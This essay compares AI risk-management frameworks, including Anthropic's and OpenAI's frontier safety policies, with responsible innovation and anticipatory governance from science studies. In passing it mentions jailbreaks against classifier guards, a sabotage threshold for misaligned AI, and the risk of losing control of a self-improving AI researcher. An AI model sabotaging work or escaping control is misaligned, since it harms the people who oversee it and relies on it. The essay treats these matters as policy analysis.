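# Responsible Innovation and Anticipatory Governance as Alternatives to AI Risk Management

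## What does AI risk management do, and what does it leave out?

Risk management is the usual way governments and companies try to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. Risk managers identify the hazards of an activity, estimate how likely and severe each one is, and reduce them to a level someone judges acceptable. Engineers and regulators used this method on aircraft, chemical plants and medicines for decades before anyone applied it to AI.

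Responsible innovation and anticipatory governance come from science and technology studies (STS), the study of how societies and technologies shape each other. Responsible innovation is a framework for steering research through anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. Anticipatory governance aims to build a society's capacity to steer a technology while it still can. Scholars in both traditions want people to ask what a technology is for, who chose it and what the alternatives were, and argue that risk managers rarely do.

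### The risk-management cycle

AI risk management usually has five steps, though standards bodies name them slightly differently. Suppose a hospital wants software to rank emergency patients by urgency.

1. Identify. Staff list what could go wrong. The software might rank patients with unusual symptoms too low, or nurses might stop checking its rankings.
2. Estimate. They attach a likelihood and a severity to each item, for instance by running the software on old records and counting the heart attacks it would have left waiting.
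3. Evaluate. They compare the estimate with a criterion, such as the error rate of the nurses who do the ranking now.
4. Treat. If the risk is too high they retrain the software, require a nurse to confirm each ranking, limit it to adults, or drop it.
5. Monitor. They watch the software in use, because patients and habits change, and feed what they learn back into the list.

Most of this is technical work. Evaluation is different, because no test can tell the hospital how many missed heart attacks it should tolerate.

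The best-known risk management framework for AI is *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, summarises its four functions. Govern covers top-level policy and organisational culture, Map covers a system's context, risks and potential benefits, Measure covers assessing and quantifying the risks, and Manage covers acting on them. Once governance is in place, NIST expects most users to begin with Map, but it lets them take the functions in any order and wants them to keep repeating the process. Each organisation sets its own tolerable level of risk.

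The European Union's legislators settled part of that choice themselves. In the AI Act of 2024 they sorted AI systems mainly by use:

- They banned some practices outright, including social scoring and certain kinds of harmful manipulation.
- They classed others as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people's credit, and attached duties to them.
- They asked for disclosure in a lighter tier, so that people know when they are talking to a chatbot.
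- They left most remaining systems without new duties.

A developer therefore starts by looking up the system's use, which largely determines its tier. General-purpose models fit this badly because they have no single use. The legislators added a class for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" and presumed that it includes any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

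For high-risk systems, Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate and evaluate them, adopt measures to address them, and repeat this process throughout the system's life. It covers only risks that design, development or better technical information can reasonably reduce. If a hiring tool gradually erodes a profession's judgement, redesigning the tool will not help, so Article 9 does not require the provider to consider that harm.

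### One capability through a frontier safety framework

Several companies that build the most capable general-purpose models have written frontier safety frameworks, policies that tie dangerous capability levels to safeguards. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, published its first in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, describes itself as "our voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems". It uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic handles other concerns elsewhere. Its page of voluntary commitments describes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, whose subjects include offensive cyber capabilities and harmful manipulation.

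The policy sets thresholds for four capabilities: helping people make known chemical or biological weapons, helping them make new ones, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and automating research. The threshold for known weapons is the fullest example because models have already reached it.

Risk management starts with a threat model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for February 2026 describes individuals or small groups with limited resources who use a model to gain access to weapons with potential for catastrophic damage. The company's policy turns this threat model into a threshold, which a model crosses if it can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such a weapon and deploy it.

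Evaluators then have to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the company's August report, the evidence includes tests on realistic biological tasks, trials that compare people working with and without the model, and expert impressions. In February Anthropic judged its strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, to have high levels of biological and chemical knowledge, and kept it under stricter protections than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4. In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) presented Claude Mythos Preview, the successor to Opus 4.6, as the company's most capable model to date. According to *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary, Mythos Preview has likely crossed the threshold and can save even experts substantial time.

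Crossing the line triggers the safeguards that Anthropic calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Separate models called classifier guards monitor conversations in real time and block dangerous ones, though vetted users can get exemptions. Anthropic pays outsiders bounties for finding jailbreaks, which are ways around the guards. Staff look for signs of misuse, and security controls make the model's weights harder to steal. In February, Anthropic rated the risk remaining with these safeguards as "very low but not negligible".

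Monitoring has since revealed a large gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* highlighted a disclosure in the August report that traffic from contractors who rate the models' answers had run without the biological classifiers for eleven months. According to thezvi, an "internal use" flag had switched them off for roughly 50,000 people. Anthropic's main worry was that there might be other mistakes of the same kind. It has also worked on the classifiers themselves. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built an automated system for finding jailbreaks, compared it with the bug bounties it ran between April and September, and, about three months early, met its goal of matching them.

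### What the approach does well

A worried reader can hold Anthropic to much of this. The threshold describes what a model enables a certain kind of person to do, which experimenters can test, if imperfectly. The policy also names the people responsible. A Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant development and deployment decisions, and staff can report breaches anonymously. The chief executive and that officer sign off each Risk Report, which the company must produce every three to six months. If their case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve the report. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures.

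Outsiders can also challenge the reasoning. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of the February report in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. Its reviewers saw non-public material, found significant problems with the analytical rigour, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had written down a specific argument that they could check, which a general promise to act responsibly would not have provided.

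Outside review of this kind is still mostly optional. Anthropic requires it only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. The trust may request a review at other times, but thezvi notes that it had not done so for the August report.

The thresholds can also change. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it cannot specify in detail, in advance, which evaluations will show that a model has crossed one. In 2026 it reworded the threshold for new weapons in May, and the one for automated research in April and July. After the July change, a model would not cross the research threshold merely because AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. The overall pace of progress would have to roughly double. Anthropic gives sensible reasons for the changes. It wants to catch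 the start of runaway acceleration and has found that hard to define. Thezvi worries that companies will adjust a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. That would undermine the main reason to set a threshold in advance, which is to constrain people when they would rather not be constrained.

### The objection from science and technology studies

STS scholars accept most of what risk managers do with a known hazard, but they criticize what has to be in place before the risk management cycle can start.

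Somebody must first define the hazard. Sheila Jasanoff, in *Technologies of Humility* (2003), argued that formal methods such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis direct attention to what analysts can measure and away from what lies outside their frame. The August report gives her argument some support. Thezvi finds it odd that Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of the report's core threat models. He also objects that its account of misalignment covers intentional harm by an AI system and excludes sloppy work and honest mistakes, although the damage he had seen in recent incidents at OpenAI, a rival developer, was mostly incidental. Each step of the analysis can be sound and still miss such cases, because nobody put them on the list. (Risk managers can answer that the list is open to revision, and it is.)

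The estimates then need something to rest on. Andy Stirling, a scholar of science policy, reserves the word risk for cases in which people know both the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Where they know the outcomes but not the odds he speaks of uncertainty, and where they know neither, of ignorance. Past experience supplies the odds for car accidents. It supplies few for a weapon that nobody has made. Anthropic called new chemical and biological weapons "an inherently uncertain threat model" in February, and the numbers in its August report, as thezvi relays them, show how uncertain:

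| Step | Anthropic's estimate |
|---|---|
| A given well-resourced actor makes an attempt | 1% to 10% |
| An attempt produces something much worse than COVID-19 | 1% to 10% |
| Somebody uses or releases the result, per decade | 5% to 20% |

Multiplying these factors gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for a single actor. The report's overall range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which fits about ten such actors. The top of that range is 400 times the bottom. Thezvi thinks even the top is too low, given how often laboratories have had accidents, and the data cannot show whether he or the company is right. The exercise is still somewhat useful because it lets a critic see which factor he disputes, but it is too imprecise to support fine judgements about what risk is acceptable.

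The third complaint is that assessment comes too late, and Anthropic's policy supports this criticism. A Risk Report covers models that the company has already deployed, publicly or in some cases internally. When an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, the company must produce an analysis within 30 days of determining this, but staff are already using the model by then. Anthropic does promise to delay development in some circumstances, chiefly when it has a clear lead over its competitors. Ordinarily, though, the company assesses a model after deciding to build it, and the policy does not require it to justify that decision.

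### The dilemma of control

The timing matters because of a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life people can change it easily, but they do not yet know what it will do. Once its effects are plain, so much else depends on it that change is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of the motor car. In the first decade of the twentieth century, a British Royal Commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. Nobody on the commission could have estimated the toll of smog, congestion and road deaths. By the time others could, planners had laid out suburbs, shops and workplaces for drivers, and governments had to deal with the harm through catalytic converters, seat belts and speed limits. Those measures saved many lives but left most of the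 dependence on cars in place.

Risk management works best late in a technology's development, when hazards have been identified and engineers can work on them. Frontier safety frameworks are partly an attempt to act earlier. Anthropic set a threshold for new biological weapons before it judged any of its models able to help make them, which showed more foresight than the Royal Commission did. But such thresholds help only with dangers that somebody has already imagined, and dependence on the technology grows in the meantime. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, so it declines to commit unilaterally to the measures it recommends for the whole industry. This difficulty in pausing is characteristic of Collingridge's late stage, which AI has reached while its effects are still largely unknown.

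### Does any framework ask whether to build?

All three do this to some extent, and NIST comes closest. It wants organisations to know enough about a system's likely impacts by the end of the Map stage to decide whether to design, develop or deploy it. It also tells them to record the expected benefits and consider viable alternatives that do not use AI. An organisation that took this seriously would sometimes decide not to build the system. But the guide is voluntary, and the people who decide whether to go ahead are usually those who proposed the system.

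For the practices they banned, the EU's legislators decided themselves whether the systems should be built. They objected to social scoring partly because it offends human dignity and equality, and no safeguard could meet that objection because it concerns the purpose of the practice. For every permitted use, they left the decision to build with the developer.

Anthropic weighs benefits explicitly. Each Risk Report must contain a "risk-benefit determination" explaining whether the benefits justify the risks the company has found, and why. In February it concluded that its development and deployment so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because they kept it in a position to do potentially beneficial things. The benefits it examines are those of being a frontier company: especially useful deployments, safety practices that others can copy, and informing the world about AI. In the August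 report, thezvi finds that the list includes Anthropic's support for some safety legislation and its delay in releasing Mythos Preview. He sees some merit in several of these claims and adds that the company "cannot be objective about this".

The weighing compares a world in which Anthropic builds frontier models with one in which it abstains and others carry on. That comparison is reasonable for a company deciding whether to stay in business, but besides the problem of bias, it also leaves out what STS scholars call purpose questions, such as whether anybody needs such a system or what else the same money and talent could produce.

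In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), recalls that he once faced the "basic, haunting question" of whether to work on AI at all. Part of his answer was that the size of the risks depends on how people build it. His proposals for legislation follow from this view. Companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they begin training a new frontier model, and regulators could block the training if they found the risks unacceptable (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Assessing models before training would answer the complaint about timing, but a company that passed would still not have to tell the regulator what the model was for.

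## What are responsible innovation and anticipatory governance?

Both frameworks are older than the debate over frontier AI. American scholars developed anticipatory governance in the 2000s while studying nanotechnology, the design of materials at the scale of atoms. A few years later, British scholars developed responsible innovation with the research councils, which distribute public money to UK scientists, partly in response to a disputed geoengineering project.

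### Anticipatory governance and American nanotechnology

In the 1970s the US Congress opened an Office of Technology Assessment to inform it early about the good and bad effects of new technologies, and in 1995 it closed the office. Guston and Sarewitz (2002) argued in *Real-time technology assessment* that assessors came in too late, advising society on how to respond only after scientists had developed a technology. A politician usually had to request a study, and the people who wrote it had little contact with laboratories. The federal government also paid for research on the ethical, legal and social implications of programmes such as the Human Genome Project, but that work had little connection with the science or with funding decisions.

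Guston and Sarewitz, two scholars of science policy, wanted social scientists to do four things while the research was still going on:

- Study past cases, such as the public's different reactions to genetically modified medicines and crops.
- Map who is researching what, and where.
- Track what people know, hope and fear about the field, through surveys and analysis of the news.
- Bring researchers and members of the public together to discuss scenarios of where the work might lead.

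One of their examples was artificial zeolites, crystals with tiny pores that engineers might shape to trap a particular pollutant. The crystals could be released into dirty air to clean it, but people would probably worry about breathing them in. Under the proposal, social scientists would find out about that worry while the idea was still on paper. They would write a scenario with the laboratory, ask members of the public to rework it, and watch whether the scientists then changed their research questions. The two scholars offered the testable hypothesis that researchers who deliberate with the public will change their priorities.

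Anticipatory governance does not require knowing the future. A town can adopt building codes and emergency plans without knowing years ahead where a hurricane will land. Guston and Sarewitz wanted science policy to work in a similar way, through small decisions that people monitor and correct. In 2002, however, they wrote that the development of technology was largely unpredictable "and thus not subject to anticipatory governance". Guston later adopted the phrase after separating anticipation from prediction. *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston, 2010) traces "anticipate" to Latin words for taking something into possession beforehand and connects it with "capacity".

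Nanotechnology suited the experiment because it had attracted money and extreme claims before it had many products. The US government put more than $400 million into the field in the 2001 fiscal year and promised sweeping benefits, while Bill Joy, a prominent technology entrepreneur, warned of disaster from machines that copy themselves. In 2003 Congress passed a nanotechnology act that required research on the social side of the field, regular public input, and the integration of societal concerns into laboratory work. In *Contradictory intent*, Fisher and Mahajan found an unresolved tension in the law, because Congress wanted the technology quickly but also wanted people to stop and consider it.

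The National Science Foundation then held a competition for a centre on nanotechnology in society. It had planned to fund one centre at about $13 million, but gave $6.2 million to Arizona State University, where Guston worked, and $5 million to the University of California, Santa Barbara. The Arizona team responded to the smaller budget by dropping two of its four planned themes: environmental health and safety, and equity and political economy.

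Guston made anticipatory governance the Arizona centre's main idea. He defines it as a capacity, spread throughout society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". It responds to Collingridge's dilemma of control by proposing that people can prepare to notice a technology's effects and act on them in time. Guston also wants them to see the many options between "do" and "ban", such as licences, liability rules, testing, codes of conduct, protest and the choices that scientists make at the bench.

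The approach rests on three capacities, and the centre tried each of them:

- Foresight means working with several plausible futures. In one workshop the centre's staff joined a laboratory that was designing a table-top device to find signs of disease in blood, urine or saliva before a patient has symptoms. The scientists changed the focus of their research afterwards.
- Engagement means a two-way exchange between scientists and the public. In 2008 the centre ran a forum at six sites across the United States, where lay citizens deliberated on nanotechnology and human enhancement.
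- Integration means close work between natural and social scientists, often inside the laboratory. Ten doctoral students carried out a set of twenty laboratory studies on three continents, and typically found that the scientists became more aware of social questions and altered some of their practices.

In his slides *Anticipatory Governance*, Guston (2011) gives the reason for integration: "Scientists know things we don't, and vice versa". Barben, Fisher and colleagues (2008) argued in *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* that nobody can build these capacities one at a time. Citizens need scenarios to discuss, and a social scientist in a laboratory needs to know what citizens value.

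These results come from the director's own account of his centre. They are good evidence that scientists will sometimes change course when somebody raises social questions with them, but they provide little evidence about whether a whole society can steer a technology, as promised in the definition.

In *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), Guston responded to critics of the approach. Some said that "nanotechnology" is too vague a category to govern. Others said that the public knows almost nothing about it, so asking for opinions is pointless. Still others said that scholars who work so closely with scientists become complicit in the ambitions they ought to question. Bennett and Sarewitz give the complicity charge some historical support. They observe that scholars of science and society took up nanotechnology only when federal research money for it appeared, in about 2001, and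 so had little part in framing the public debate. Guston concedes that his approach may not be a complete solution, but he thinks it can give a voice to people whom others had left out and push technology in a more humane direction.

### Responsible innovation and the UK research councils

*Responsible research and innovation* (Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe, 2012) describes two worries that came together in Britain. One was about the dilemma of control, at a time when risk-based regulation was the main way of governing innovation. The other was about what the public was getting from science and what part the public played in setting research agendas.

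The same three scholars published the full framework in 2013, in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*. They define responsible innovation as taking care of the future through shared stewardship of science and innovation in the present. Responsibility in this sense looks forward. A court asks who caused a harm, whereas these scholars want researchers and funders to ask what they ought to be looking after now. They divide the task into four dimensions, most of which have a counterpart in Arizona:

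- Anticipation is thinking systematically about several possible futures, without claiming to predict one. It is very close to foresight.
- Reflexivity is examining the assumptions, commitments and values behind one's own work and institution. One recommended method is to place social scientists and ethicists in laboratories, which is what the Americans call integration.
- Inclusion is bringing publics and affected groups into decisions, including decisions about how to frame the issue. It corresponds to engagement.
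- Responsiveness is the capacity to change the direction of a project, or stop it, in answer to what people have learned. None of the three American capacities matches it.

Reflexivity and integration match only loosely. Integration is an arrangement of people and reflexivity is a habit of mind, so a laboratory could employ an ethicist and learn nothing from her. It matters more that Guston's list of capacities has no counterpart to responsiveness. He hopes that people will act on what they learn, since acting is part of his definition, but he does not list it as a capacity that somebody has to build. The British scholars do, so a critic can say that an organisation has failed even if it has held workshops, hired ethicists and consulted the public.

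The dimensions are meant to help people deal with a set of questions. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten took these from an analysis of the concerns that ran through 17 UK public dialogues on science and technology, events at which members of the public discussed a new field and said what they thought of it. They sorted the questions into three groups, which run roughly as follows:

| Group | Questions |
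|---|---|
| Product | Who would get the benefits, and who would bear the risks? What other effects can we foresee, and how might they change? What do we not know? What might we never know? |
| Process | How should people draw up standards and apply them? How should they define and measure risks and benefits? Who is in control? Who is taking part? Who will take responsibility if things go wrong? How do we know that we are right? |
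| Purpose | Why are the researchers doing this? Are their motives open, and in the public interest? Who will benefit, and what will they gain? What are the alternatives? |

Regulators already deal with many product questions, especially those about risk. Research ethics committees deal with some process questions, such as whether trial volunteers have consented. Hardly any official body has the job of asking purpose questions.

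The list has some authority because it reflects questions that people raised in the dialogues across many fields. The dialogues do not show that it is universal, since they all took place in one country and their organisers chose the subjects. The wording also fits publicly funded researchers best, since taxpayers have an obvious right to ask them why they are doing something. A private company may reply that its motives are its own business, and somebody then has to explain why others are entitled to know them.

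### Who should say what innovation is for?

René von Schomberg, a philosopher and official at the European Commission, was developing a different version of responsible innovation in Brussels. In May 2011, he and his colleagues brought together academics, research funders and consultants to discuss a new policy called responsible research and innovation (RRI), according to EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history. The Commission later built RRI into its research funding.

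The two versions have much in common. De Saille (2015) finds general agreement that innovators should serve social needs, respond to ethical and environmental effects as a project develops, and hold a two-way dialogue with the public. The versions differ on whether anyone should specify the right goals in advance.

Von Schomberg (2013) argues in *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation* that modern states have divided up responsibility in an odd way. He begins with Bartolomeu de Gusmão, a Portuguese priest who offered his king a flying machine in the early eighteenth century and warned that criminals would use it to escape abroad. The king decided to keep the machine in trusted hands and threatened imitators with death. Responsibility then meant controlling who could use an invention. In a market economy, nearly anyone may use one, and the state requires the producer to show that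 the product is effective, of good quality and safe.

Officials therefore have formal duties about harm but none about benefit. If people buy a product, it is treated as beneficial. The justification for public research spending is equally weak. Von Schomberg cites an estimate that if the EU spent 3% of its GDP on research and development, it could gain 3.7 million jobs and close to €800 billion a year by 2025. The estimate doesn't depend on which technologies the spending produces. He thinks a government that spends public money to change society should be able to say which changes it wants.

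Responsible innovation needs a standard for judging which goals are worth pursuing. Some philosophers would have scientists and citizens deliberate on the common good, but von Schomberg doubts that communities with competing ideas of the good life would ever agree. He instead uses the goals in Article 3 of the Treaty on European Union, which include sustainable development, social justice, equality between women and men, a competitive social market economy, a high level of environmental protection, and scientific and technological advance. European governments have already agreed to these goals through democratic procedures, so officials can cite them without imposing their own philosophy. He then turns to the "grand challenges" of EU research policy, such as climate change, ageing societies and pandemics, which funders can use to choose projects.

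The main objection is that the treaty does not settle hard cases. It lists economic competitiveness and social protection as goals without ranking them. Technological advance is also a goal, so almost any new product serves at least one, and an official who wants to fund it can usually find a clause to cite. The treaty's democratic legitimacy is also weaker than von Schomberg suggests. According to EHNE, French and Dutch voters rejected the planned European constitution in 2005, and Irish voters rejected its successor, the Lisbon Treaty, in 2008. Ireland approved it in a second vote in 2009. A company in California can also object that it never agreed to the treaty's goals.

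Relying on rights could strengthen his position, because rights can rule a project out even when it serves many good ends. In *RRI as a governance paradigm*, Arnaldi, Gorgoni and Pariotti argue that RRI's reference to fundamental rights sets it apart from other approaches to responsibility, and that rights can stimulate innovation as well as limit it. Rights give officials firmer grounds for refusing a project, but help less with choosing between two projects that both respect people's rights.

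Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten describe how people should deliberate on ends, but leave them to decide which ends are right. The case for this choice is that people disagree about values and that new technologies raise issues the drafters of older documents did not consider. A fixed list of ends would let its writers decide the framing, which the public dialogues suggest is often what people want to contest. Responsiveness would also mean little if nobody could revise the goals.

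Ruggiu (2018), in *The Rising Model of the Responsible Research and Innovation*, calls this version "socio-empirical" because it relies on involving everyone from an early stage. But a well-run process can still approve a bad project. Whoever convenes the discussion picks the participants and the briefing papers, and decides when it ends. If the outcome is unjust, a critic who can appeal only to the procedure must show that it was run badly, even though her complaint is about the result.

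Defenders of the 2013 framework can answer that it has more moral content than this objection allows, since asking whether motives are in the public interest, or who bears the risks, already reflects a concern for fairness and the public good. But this answer brings the framework closer to von Schomberg's position, because it means that some values come before the discussion. He has also moved toward the framework, saying in Elephant in the Lab's *René von Schomberg on Responsible Innovation and its dimension of societal impact* that innovation policy should be both "value-driven and deliberative". The two sides still disagree about what to do when a fair discussion produces a result that conflicts with a declared value. Von Schomberg can appeal to a text, while the British scholars would continue the discussion.

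### Putting an automated AI researcher through both lists

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher, a system that can carry out substantial AI research projects by itself, by March 2028. Sam Altman, its chief executive, made the date public in October 2025. He said the company might fail completely, and that being open about the goal was in the public interest because the effects could be so large.

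OpenAI's frontier safety framework is called the Preparedness Framework. In the version of April 2025, "AI self-improvement" is one of three kinds of capability that the company tracks, along with biological and chemical capabilities and cyberattacks. An evaluator who applied that version to the 2028 target would work through these questions:

1. How could the system cause severe harm? OpenAI's main concern is that AI research could speed up so much that new dangers appear faster than people can find and deal with them, including the danger of losing control of the system.
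2. Has a model reached the threshold? The highest level, "Critical", covers fully automated AI research. A model reaches it if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps that up for several months.
3. What safeguards does this level call for? OpenAI undertook to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met the Critical standard.
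4. Are the safeguards good enough? An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide, with a committee of the board overseeing them.

This demanding list has an awkward result, because a successful automated researcher would be at or close to the level at which OpenAI promised to stop. People can see that conflict without responsible innovation. But the evaluator starts from the capability and asks whether the company can handle it safely, so she has no reason to ask why the company set the target.

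Some of the 2013 questions cover the same ground. She will already have considered what else might go wrong, what she does not know, how to measure the risks and how to check that she is right. She will also have thought about control, though mostly about whether people can control the system. The 2013 question is about which people are in control. Other questions have no place on her list:

| Question | Who could answer it |
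|---|---|
| Who would get the benefits, and who would bear the risks? | Economists and trade unions, with OpenAI's plans for using and selling the system |
| How should anyone measure the benefits? | Scientists outside the company, who could say which results are worth having |
| Who took part in choosing the goal? | OpenAI |
| Who will take responsibility if things go wrong? | Legislators and courts, who settle liability |
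| Why build it? | OpenAI's executives, and investors who have heard their plans |
| Is the motive in the public interest? | Elected governments, perhaps with advice from a mini-public, a small and diverse group of citizens who study an issue and deliberate on it |
| What are the alternatives? | Researchers in other fields, public funders and OpenAI's own staff |

The question about benefits and risks shows what a safety framework can leave out. Under the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm would be severe, measurable, and either sudden or impossible to reverse. Suppose the system worked safely, but over ten years most of the ability to do AI research passed from universities and small firms to whoever owned the most computers. Nobody would have died and nothing would have triggered a warning, but many people would want a say in whether it happened.

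There is more than one plausible reason for OpenAI to automate AI research. The company can say that faster AI research would speed up the rest of science, and that automated researchers could work on safety too. It can also say that AI research is a sensible field to automate early because software experiments are quick to run and check. A sceptic would say that rivals have similar plans and that competition explains the target date. Only the company's leaders know how much each reason mattered. Altman's openness partly meets the demand for transparent motives, because outsiders can now debate the target. But he explained only why he announced the goal, so people would still have to ask him why OpenAI has it.

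Outsiders could contribute most by helping to assess the alternatives. OpenAI could build tools that make human researchers faster but leave them in charge of their projects. It could limit the automated researcher to safety work, or set a later date. It could use some of the same computing power to automate research into, say, antibiotics. The company is best placed to estimate what each option would cost, but it has no special standing to judge which would benefit everyone else most.

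The dispute over ends also applies to this project. An EU official following von Schomberg could support it by citing technological advance and competitiveness. Another could oppose it by citing full employment, and the treaty does not rank these goals. Scholars following the 2013 framework would want OpenAI to consult a wide range of people on the question and be ready to change its plans. OpenAI would choose whom to consult unless a government did.

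OpenAI could answer every question in the table honestly and carry on as before. Its own safety framework at least included a point at which the company said it would stop, whereas the 2013 questions include none. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten rely instead on responsiveness, which requires someone with the power to change the project and the willingness to use it.

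## How can researchers anticipate consequences and question their own assumptions?

In responsible innovation, researchers learn how a project may need to change through anticipation, which means considering its possible consequences, and reflexivity, which means questioning their own assumptions. They can start on both without a new law. They have tried scenario workshops, social scientists in the laboratory, compulsory paragraphs on possible consequences in papers, and panels that can hold back a grant. Most of these attempts produced a list of possible harms, and only a few led anyone to ask why the work should go ahead.

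### How anticipation differs from prediction

A forecaster tries to say what will probably happen. When the forecast is rain, people pick up an umbrella. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, points out that even here the forecast does not settle what to do, because the umbrella makes sense only to someone who would rather stay dry. He uses "anticipation" broadly, for any use of a picture of the future to guide action now, and distinguishes four approaches:

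| Approach | How people treat a picture of the future | What they do with uncertainty | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | As what is likely to happen | Reduce it | Risk assessment |
| Strategic | As a target to reach or avoid | Reduce it | A research roadmap |
| Exploratory | As one of several plausible or desirable futures | Accept it | A scenario workshop |
| Critical | As something that particular people made, on assumptions of their own | Argue about it politically | A study of promoters' promises |

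Supporters of responsible innovation and anticipatory governance reject prediction as a basis for steering new technology. One reason is that the evidence is usually missing, especially for "soft" effects such as changes in culture, morality or the balance of power. Another is that forecasters have to assume that some things will stay the same. If they assume that today's companies, laws and markets will continue, people who rely on their forecasts will tend to plan for more of what they already have.

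Responsible innovation scholars have reservations about the strategic approach to anticipation. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten include scenario planning among their methods but warn that narrow use of it can make a technology look inevitable. A roadmap requires a fixed goal, and these scholars want people to discuss what the goal should be. Exploring several futures keeps that discussion open, but Urueña accepts that a set of scenarios gives no concrete direction by itself.

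The difference between anticipation and prediction also affects how to judge the work. In *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025) imagine developers who foresee a harm and act in time to prevent it. Their forecast turns out false even though they anticipated well. But someone who warned of a harm that was never going to happen could claim the same success. Katzman and colleagues want evaluators to look at how the developers ran the exercise, what they wrote down and whether they acted on what they foresaw, rather than whether the forecast came true. That can show whether the developers took the exercise seriously, but not whether the warning was right.

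### One scenario exercise, from the invitations to the decision

Katzman and colleagues offer a hypothetical case that shows what a thorough exercise would involve. The US Department of Veterans Affairs has a backlog of veterans waiting to see a counsellor, and it proposes to give them a chatbot on their phones in the meantime. With a few details added to their sketch, the exercise could run like this:

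1. The organisers decide who takes part. Engineers and managers would come anyway. Katzman and colleagues add social scientists and transgender veterans, who might notice sooner that the chatbot excludes some users or handles sensitive subjects badly.
2. They set the boundaries. If they study only the app, they will look for bad answers. If they include the counselling service around it, they can also ask what happens to the counsellors.
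3. They collect inputs, such as waiting times, the record of earlier mental-health apps, the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and what veterans tell them in workshops.
4. The participants write several short scenarios. In one, veterans lean on the chatbot so heavily that they stop seeing human counsellors. In another, managers point to the app's popularity and cut in-person services. In a third, abortion becomes illegal, and the data that some users have shared could be turned against them.
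5. They argue about each scenario. Who finds it plausible? Does anybody want it? What would have to happen first, and who could prevent it?
6. They turn the answers into decisions and name the people responsible. The department might train its staff alongside the app, promise not to use it as a reason for cuts, protect the data, and settle in advance what happens in a crisis, since calling the police may not be what a veteran wants.
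7. Later the department checks whether access to care has changed, especially for groups it had served badly, and whether those groups trust what it did.

The output is a few stories and a list of commitments. The stories can reveal problems that a safety test of the chatbot would miss, such as a manager's plan to cut counsellors, though they would make poor forecasts. Katzman and colleagues group the work into planning, foresight, action and governance, and evaluation (P-FAGE). They make planning a separate stage because early choices limit everything that follows. They also think that developers who cannot reduce a risk enough should consider stopping.

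Even this exercise could miss the questions about purpose. Everyone has started from the chatbot, so nobody has to ask why the backlog exists or whether the same money would pay for more counsellors. *Enacting anticipatory heuristics* (2023) quotes von Schomberg's 2012 complaint about foresight projects that begin with "naïve product scenes" and so ignore how the problem was defined. The example is a plan to counter climate change by injecting sulphate into the stratosphere. A group that compares good and bad scenarios for the injection has already accepted a technical answer, and has no occasion to discuss the industrial system that causes the warming.

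The proposed remedy is for participants to first examine the promises and assumptions each of them brings, then discuss which problem they want to solve, and only later consider the effects of a particular technology. The veterans' workshop would start with the waiting list and then discuss the chatbot as one possible answer to it.

### Nordmann's objection to imagined futures

The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks that some talk about the future does harm. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticised writers on nanotechnology, on either side, who debated whether people should enhance their bodies and minds. One of his examples, as Urueña reports it, is roughly that if scientists could connect brains directly to machines, the research would threaten privacy, because machines could read people's minds. The sentence begins with something that may never happen, but by the end the "if"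 has dropped out and the reader is worrying about mind-reading as though it were on its way.

Another of his examples is molecular manufacturing, the idea of building goods atom by atom. If it arrives within 20 to 50 years, the argument goes, people must prepare for global abundance and reorganise their economies. People make arguments of the same form about AI and jobs.

Nordmann objected that ethicists who argue this way accept a promoter's claim that the technology is feasible, and that even the critics among them help to spread it. He also argued that they make the technology look inevitable and neglect what engineers are building now. Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*, a blog account of his argument, quotes him as saying that "ethical concern is a scarce resource". In a later essay on responsible innovation, he concluded that it did not need anticipation. He doubted that anyone could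 know enough about the future to govern by it, and he feared that people who tried would overrate their control and overlook what was in front of them.

Several scholars answered that they had never claimed such knowledge. According to Urueña, Simone van der Burg sees anticipation as reflection that keeps people from deciding blindly. Marianne Boenink argues that good scenarios emphasise how easily things could turn out otherwise, and that working with them trains practical judgement. Cynthia Selin regretted that Nordmann had ignored futures studies, where scholars have long compared the ways people use the future.

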